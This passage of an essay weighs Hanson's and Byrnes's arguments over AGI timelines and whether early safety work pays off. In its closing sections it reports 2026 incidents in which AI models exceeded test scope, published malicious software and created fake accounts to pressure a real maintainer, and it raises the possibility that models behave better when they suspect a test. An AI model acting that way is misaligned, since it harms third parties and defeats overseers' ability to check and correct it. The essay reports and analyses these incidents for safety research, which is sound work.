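Hanson also worried that early warnings make later ones less credible. He said enthusiasts have been announcing for 50 years that now is the time for space colonisation, so when the time does come, people may wait too long because they have learned to ignore such announcements. He thought AI had the same problem after 70 years of warnings that the robots were about to arrive. If a pipe holds, an engineer who warned only that it could break keeps some credibility, while one who said it would break soon does not.

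Byrnes replied that nearly everything he read in favour of AGI safety work was "scrupulously careful" to disclaim any confidence about dates, and presented the work as important whenever AGI might arrive. He presumed he and Hanson were reading different things. He was sure people on the internet had said all kinds of crazy things about AGI, but suggested this couldn't be helped.

Byrnes's argument defends the experts, but they weren't Hanson's main target. Hanson complained that a hundred careful experts can't control the message when 100,000 fans are loudly repeating it too, and Byrnes more or less concedes this. Neither offered a remedy, though Hanson wished there were fewer fans.

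Byrnes also called it an open secret that many people who work full-time on AGI safety think AGI will probably come soon. He attributed this to self-selection, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to take the job. That explanation is sensible, but it gives outsiders a reason to discount what these people believe. Some outsiders will also eventually notice if experts say publicly that nobody knows when AGI will come but privately think it will probably be soon.

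There is little evidence that crying wolf has done much damage. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes imagined today's campaigners saying that people had warned about AI in general terms since Alan Turing, 75 years ago, and that almost nobody cared until they could see LLMs for themselves. He didn't dispute this. If that account is right, the early warnings did little harm because few people were listening.

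The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a different kind of disbelief in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026). Twenty years ago, he writes, even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and solved major mathematical problems. Both have now happened, and he complains that some people respond by naming the next thing AI can't do. Those people ignored an alarm they had chosen themselves, so their disbelief doesn't seem to come from being tired of false alarms.

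### The dates since 2019

Hanson's view has hardly changed. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he gave 2150 as his median date for human-level AI. The article is probably from about 2022, since he named GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E as the systems making news. He was "pretty sure" that human-level AI wouldn't come within thirty years and was happy to bet on it, which is close to the claim Byrnes had been nervous about attributing to him. He also guessed that brain emulations were slightly more likely than LLMs to reach human level first.

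Byrnes's estimate hasn't changed much either. In June 2025 he gave "probably 5 to 25 years" for the new kind of AI he expects, and added "who knows". His timeline counted as short in 2019, but by 2025 many of his colleagues expected LLMs to become AGI within a few years. He thought LLMs would never scale to superintelligence, whatever anyone added to them.

Even if he is right about LLMs, AGI may not be far off. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* questions how new a paradigm would have to be, since AGI will very likely use neural networks and probably deep learning too. Its list of landmarks on the way to modern LLMs has a 43-year gap from 1967 to 2010, followed by gaps of seven, five and two years.

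Other forecasters' estimates vary widely. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when AI will beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) said 2047. Those dates fall just inside Hanson's thirty years, although they would be later without that assumption.

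Forecasters also keep changing their minds, which suggests that nobody knows when AGI will arrive. FutureSearch, which has tracked the dates published by well-known forecasters, found that most moved their dates closer between 2023 and 2025, though only one did so during 2025 itself. Everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 then moved it closer.

### Riemann and the billion-dollar company

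Measured capabilities have grown much faster than Hanson's survey would suggest. The evaluation group METR tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. In March 2025, METR put this length at about an hour and found that it had been doubling about every seven months, though the tasks are mostly software.

Progress in mathematics has been more dramatic. The mathematician Gowers (2026) wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* in August 2026, days after OpenAI had solved ten major problems, one of which he hadn't necessarily expected to see solved in his lifetime. He still didn't think LLMs were better than all humans at all of mathematics, because if they were, their speed would have produced a flood of results.

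Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, in 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. Independent mathematicians verified the proof the next day.

In 2025, Byrnes used the Riemann Hypothesis to show that an idea can stay hidden despite a large reward for finding it. To the objection that billions of dollars would surely have produced a proof, he answered, "Maybe! But not necessarily." The way the proof arrived fits his larger point well. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalled being asked at dinner the night before whether it was still several years off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quoted Yudkowsky's remark that forecasters had still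 put it at 2035 a week earlier. AI had already produced partial results, as Aaronson noted, but they hadn't led people to expect the rest soon.

It fits his view of LLMs much less well. In *Foom & Doom 1* he expected them to remain research aids, like a search engine or a programming tool, while people found the next paradigm. He was still unimpressed in the summer of 2026. Discussing his post *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, he argued that LLMs absorb all of human mathematics by imitation and then add a little to it. A mathematician who reads their proofs learns something as one learns a stranger's name, not as a teenager learns number theory over many years. He made this argument before Riemann, and it is harder to make now. If a model can do that, it might well find a better learning algorithm too, at least if researchers can test candidates automatically.

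Byrnes maintains that LLMs will never do a kind of "figuring things out" that people can do, but admits he finds it tricky to turn this into predictions. His one decent test is that an AGI should be able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue, with no human help. No AI has done so, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* includes among its evidence that AI still struggles to run a business. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, likewise observed that superhuman research had come before broad real-world autonomy.

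This also partly supports Hanson's view. The Riemann hypothesis has an exact statement and a proof that a machine can check, and a veteran could list both as simplifying assumptions, as with AlphaGo. But that list is getting shorter, and his estimate of 2150 now requires the remaining problems to be extraordinarily hard. The survey behind his original estimate can't support that, because it was so wrong about language.

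### Hanson's own signposts

When a reader of the interview asked which signs to watch, Hanson named the share of world income that goes to computer hardware and software, and the share of useful tasks that computers do. In the interview he had also recommended O*NET, a database with people's ratings of how automated about 800 American jobs are. He had found that the kinds of jobs that get automated had barely changed in 20 years, and that more automation had almost no effect on employment or wages. His later article ranked contributors to the world economy by income, with human workers far ahead, followed by machines other than computers, then computers, and AI a long way last.

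By the income measure, Hanson still has a case. The forecasting organisation Sage put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2025 at $30.5 billion, roughly 0.03% of the world economy. Even if that has quadrupled since, it is only about 0.1%. Computing as a whole takes a much larger share, but people who say that AGI is near are talking about these companies' products.

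One explanation for the gap between what AI can do and what it earns is that AI lacks some of the capabilities it would need. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* calls slow adoption an excuse for these missing capabilities, and cites Byrnes, who argues that an AGI should fit into the economy quickly because skilled and experienced people already do. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones, an economist who has since taken leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, gives another explanation. He argues that even if machines do most tasks, the ones people still do slowly hold back the whole economy, as the weakest link limits a chain. He thinks growth, which has been about 2% a year for the past 150 years, could exceed 5% once AI has automated nearly all tasks, but that this could take decades.

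If Jones is right, AI's share of income is a poor warning sign. Tasks that machines do cheaply tend to take a smaller share of spending, so AI could do most of the world's work while accounting for little of the world's income. Hanson expects the economy to go from doubling every 15 years to doubling every few months once human-level AI is cheap, which would leave little time to react to a late signal. The share of useful tasks that AI does is the better of his two signposts, and O*NET would be a reasonable source for measuring it if someone separated AI from other kinds of automation.

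## Is safety work worth doing before the systems exist?

Hanson wanted signposts because he thought most safety work could wait until one of them changed. He told AI Impacts that it might be time to set up a tracking system, but that it was too early to build a research field.

Hanson expected people to have more knowledge and resources later. He also thought that engineers need a particular design before they can look for failures, and that most things fail on a small scale first, often enough for people to learn from the failures.

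In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson (2022) repeated the point about resources, arguing that money invested now will pay for far more analysis later. How much more depends on how long the money is invested. At 5% a year after inflation, a dollar grows 131-fold in a century. If researchers' pay rises by 2% a year, the invested dollar will then buy about 18 times as much research as a dollar does today. After 20 years, it will buy only 1.8 times as much.

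His example of failure analysis was a nuclear plant, where engineers ask what would happen if each part, or pair of parts, failed, and then change the design. He said people almost never do this with "really abstract sparse descriptions of systems". His example of small failures was car crashes. Each crash kills few people, so it was reasonable to wait for crashes before deciding what to do about them.

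### Nuclear war in the year 1000

Bergal told Hanson that people wanted to start building a field early. He asked her to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of dealing with nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. He said building a field makes sense only if the time it takes roughly matches the time until someone needs it.

The comparison assumes that AGI is very far away. Hanson used the year 1500 in a later version, and *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a forum reply from March 2023, accepted that controlling a future technology was complicated then and still is. But the reply puts AGI within a decade or two, and nobody in 1500 was that close to the technology they had to control.

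The example of the physicist Leo Szilard is harder to reconcile with Hanson's view. Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one, and by early 1939 he was asking other physicists to keep their results secret. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. Szilard had seen the danger years before anyone had designed a bomb, but that didn't get him the cooperation he wanted.

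Hanson allowed that early work could be worthwhile if there were an unusually early choice to make, or if a problem would show no signs until it was too late. He mentioned weapons that two countries could both build but would be better off banning by treaty. He was "mostly skeptical" that AI would present many problems like this, and he doubted that people 1,000 years ago could have done anything useful about such weapons even if they had foreseen them.

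### Work that was available in 2019

In *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*, Byrnes agreed "100%" that there would be more safety work to do once people were building AGI, but he thought there was already plenty. He said he could list dozens of open problems that researchers were making progress on and that wouldn't become much easier as AGI came closer. This last claim matters most because, if it is true, waiting saves very little work.

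One of his problems was how to make prosaic AGI safe if it came from something like the deep reinforcement learning of 2019, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Such a system learns whatever earns the reward, which may not be what its designers wanted. Bergal had told Hanson about Christiano's approach, in which people would use several AIs together to check a slightly smarter AI, then use that one to help check the next, and so on. This might work even if nobody could see inside the systems.

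Byrnes also asked how to make an AGI safe if it used algorithms like the brain's. He noted that humans display "all sorts of bizarre and destructive behaviors".

A third problem was how to define a limited AGI, such as one that has little impact on the world beyond its task. Every action has endless side effects, so a usable definition has to count switching off a security camera as a large impact and making a cup of tea as a small one. It must also cover actions that nobody thought of in advance.

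Hanson has a fair answer to the first two, since both depend on what kind of AGI is built. Someone could spend ten years working on the safety of one kind, only for people to build another. The third depends much less on the design, but it is closer to the abstract theorising that Hanson thought was rarely useful.

### Choosing a path early

Byrnes's second reply addresses the exception Hanson had allowed for early choices. He saw important decisions "swooshing by us as we speak", because today's research determines which kind of AGI people end up with, and some kinds will be harder to control than others. He argued that if a dangerous line of research is still decades from success, switching to another is fairly easy, given a solid argument that the first is dangerous. Once working code is publicly available on GitHub, he thought it would be very hard to get the whole world to agree not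 to run it.

Solid arguments are hardest to find early. David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980: nobody can foresee a technology's effects well while it is still easy to change, and by the time the effects are obvious, the technology is hard to change. Hanson emphasises the difficulty of foreseeing the effects, while Byrnes emphasises the difficulty of changing the technology later.

Byrnes's list included the question of whether to build agents, tools or something else. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, a 2023 interview with the writer Richard Hanania, Hanson said that anyone worried about AI with goals should "just use the versions without goals", and pointed out that nearly all useful computer systems were specialised tools. But this advice works only if the versions without goals are good enough that people will choose them, and someone has to do the research to make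 them that good. By 2026, companies were building agents that could pursue a task for many hours without supervision, so at least for now the industry has not followed Hanson's advice.

### Five years late

Byrnes's third reply is that gradual progress can still end in disaster. He wrote that if building AGI takes *N* years and making it safe takes *N* + 5, "then we're in a bad situation". He admitted that the argument was standard and said he was trying to make it vivid.

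Byrnes imagined a scenario in which everyone gets plenty of warning about dangerous AI but nobody knows what to do about it. AI grows more powerful over a decade or two, with worse accidents every year. People have many ideas for fixing the problem, but some fail and the others make the AGI less useful, so somebody keeps experimenting with the more powerful designs. Some countries regulate, while others tell themselves that a more capable AGI would understand people better and could help chase down last year's models, which are still copying themselves around the internet.

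His argument and Hanson's fit into one formula. Suppose safety work starts after a wait of *w* years and then takes *S*(*w*) years. It finishes

*w* + *S*(*w*) − *N*

years after AGI arrives, or before it if the result is negative. Waiting another year does no harm if it makes the remaining work at least a year shorter. Hanson expects *S* to fall steeply once there are real designs to study, and Byrnes expects it to fall slowly. If AGI is 20 years away and safety takes 25, starting today leaves a gap of five years. Starting in ten years leaves the same gap only if the work has shrunk to 15 years by then. If AGI is 200 years away, people could wait 175 years even if the work never got any easier.

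But *N* + 5 doesn't show that early work helps. If people can't fix a misbehaving AGI that they can study directly, they are unlikely to do better decades earlier without one. Byrnes proposed another use for early research in a follow-up post in early 2020, *On unfixably unsafe AGI architectures*.

### AGI that nobody can fix

Byrnes used "unfixable" to mean that people would have to go back a long way and take a different path to AGI, or that no safer design exists. He was less sure what "unsafe" should mean, and left readers to choose a standard. Early research is then meant to discover that a path is a dead end while there is still time to leave it.

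Byrnes's example was an AGI whose goals shift as it learns. It might act on a concept of "doing what the human overseer would want", but as it learns more about people and the world, that concept changes and may no longer match what the overseer meant. Byrnes didn't know whether this would happen or whether it would be unfixable, but he couldn't rule it out. He said that spending a year learning how brain algorithms work had hardly helped him understand the problem. This supports his claim that such problems don't get easier as AGI research advances, though it also suggests that early work on them can be slow.

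He thought the world was especially likely to build an unfixably unsafe AGI under four conditions:

- Running it takes very little work, for instance because the code is public and works on ordinary hardware.
- The arguments that it is unsafe are complicated and uncertain, or nobody has any.
- There is no easy, low-risk way to test a proposed fix. An AGI with shifting goals might behave well for years because it hasn't yet learned enough for the fault to appear.
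- A safer design doesn't exist, or would take many years and many new ideas.

Byrnes thought the situation would be hopeless if most of these held. Some people would try the dangerous design because they thought it was the only way to stop climate change. Even careful altruists might try a fix they knew would probably fail, if they expected others to use worse ones. Confining or supervising the AGI might help, but if that made it less capable, somebody would be tempted to run it unconfined.

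A commenter objected that bad accidents might create the political will for a ban, as with human cloning and biological weapons, and that AGI accidents would be more newsworthy than climate change. Byrnes replied that the only real reason to clone a person is to impress your friends, which doesn't work if everyone is scornful, whereas someone who made AGI safe could expect money, power and respect. He added that as many as eight countries may have secret biological weapons programmes, and that far more people could experiment with AGI.

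The commenter had a good answer on cloning. A country could clone its most gifted people to advance its science, and 10,000 von Neumanns would be worth a great deal. No country seems to have tried it, so governments do sometimes forgo a large advantage. Whether they could enforce a ban on AGI depends mostly on the first of the four conditions. Inspectors could find a system that needs a huge data centre, but they would have little chance of finding the brain-like AGI that Byrnes expects to run on a gaming graphics card.

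### Twenty years or several centuries

Hanson accepted Christiano's strategies only if prosaic AGI was likely within 20 years, so much of the disagreement about waiting is about when AGI will arrive. Byrnes tried to make a case for early work that didn't depend on the date. He saw many possible paths to AGI, including brain-computer interfaces, copying the brain's algorithms, and systems that predict the world without acting in it. Some of these would take years or decades of largely separate research. Safety work could show which were more promising, so he called it urgent "even if AGI were centuries away".

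That goes too far, because Byrnes's argument works only if researchers recognise a dangerous path early, other people listen, and the choice to avoid it lasts until AGI arrives. If AGI is centuries away, that choice is very unlikely to last. The field would change direction many times, and a warning about the methods of 2020 would be of almost no use in 2300. The savings that Hanson wanted to build up would also have had time to grow.

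The argument is much stronger if AGI is 40 or 60 years away. Hanson's condition isn't met then, but a research programme that starts now could easily still be running when AGI arrives, with careers and companies depending on it. This gives Byrnes a reason for early work even if AGI isn't close, as long as it arrives much sooner than Hanson expects.

### The attacks of 2026

Accidents roughly like those Byrnes described, though far milder, have now happened. In September 2026 Anthropic reported on four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed.

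In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models internet access for its own tests. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it sent malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) said the attempt caused no real-world harm.

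Hanson could say that this is how safety work is supposed to go. The failures were fairly small, and people noticed them and now have real transcripts to study. Anthropic's tests before release missed the problem because nobody had tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added such an exercise. In a simulated version of Anthropic's own incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the later Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic also believes that an ordinary engineering measure, isolating the tests from the internet, would have prevented its incidents altogether.

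Other details fit Byrnes's story better. Anthropic had already described milder forms of the same faults, recklessness and biased reasoning, in earlier models. In July it thought the incidents were closer to operational failures. By September it had changed its mind, but it still couldn't find a single root cause. One of the four incidents happened in January and nobody noticed it until August, which shows that small failures serve as a warning only if somebody is looking for them.

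It is also hard to tell how well the fixes work. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed AISI's worst case in simulation, adding increasing evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample, although it usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples.

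Claude Opus 5.5 did much better, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. A model that behaves well when it recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. This is close to Byrnes's third condition, that nobody has an easy and safe way to check a fix.

So far, fixes have been partial and have come after the damage. Whether accidents become more common also depends on how much people use the models. A fall from 80% to 30% would reduce accidents only if the number of comparable situations grew less than 2.7-fold. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack and more safeguards are running. It also found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, so these incidents are far from the case of an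 AGI that nobody can fix.

### Two early bets

The investigation of these incidents used interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, which was already an available line of research in 2019. Bergal mentioned it to Hanson as something people could usefully work on already, and Byrnes's list of paths included a proposal by the researcher Chris Olah that relied on it. In 2026 Anthropic used it to examine Mythos 5, which had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. The results weakly suggested that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state. This modest contribution was useful because Anthropic's first diagnosis had gone wrong by taking those statements at face value.

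Byrnes's list also included "whatever MIRI is doing in their undisclosed research program". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, was looking for new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand and control than neural networks. At the end of 2020, it announced that the programme had largely failed.

Interpretability researchers could practise on real networks, and today's models developed from those networks. Hanson was right that having a concrete system to study helps, but these systems already existed when he recommended waiting. MIRI's failure is more of a problem for Byrnes, because learning early that an approach is dangerous helps little unless somebody has a safer one.
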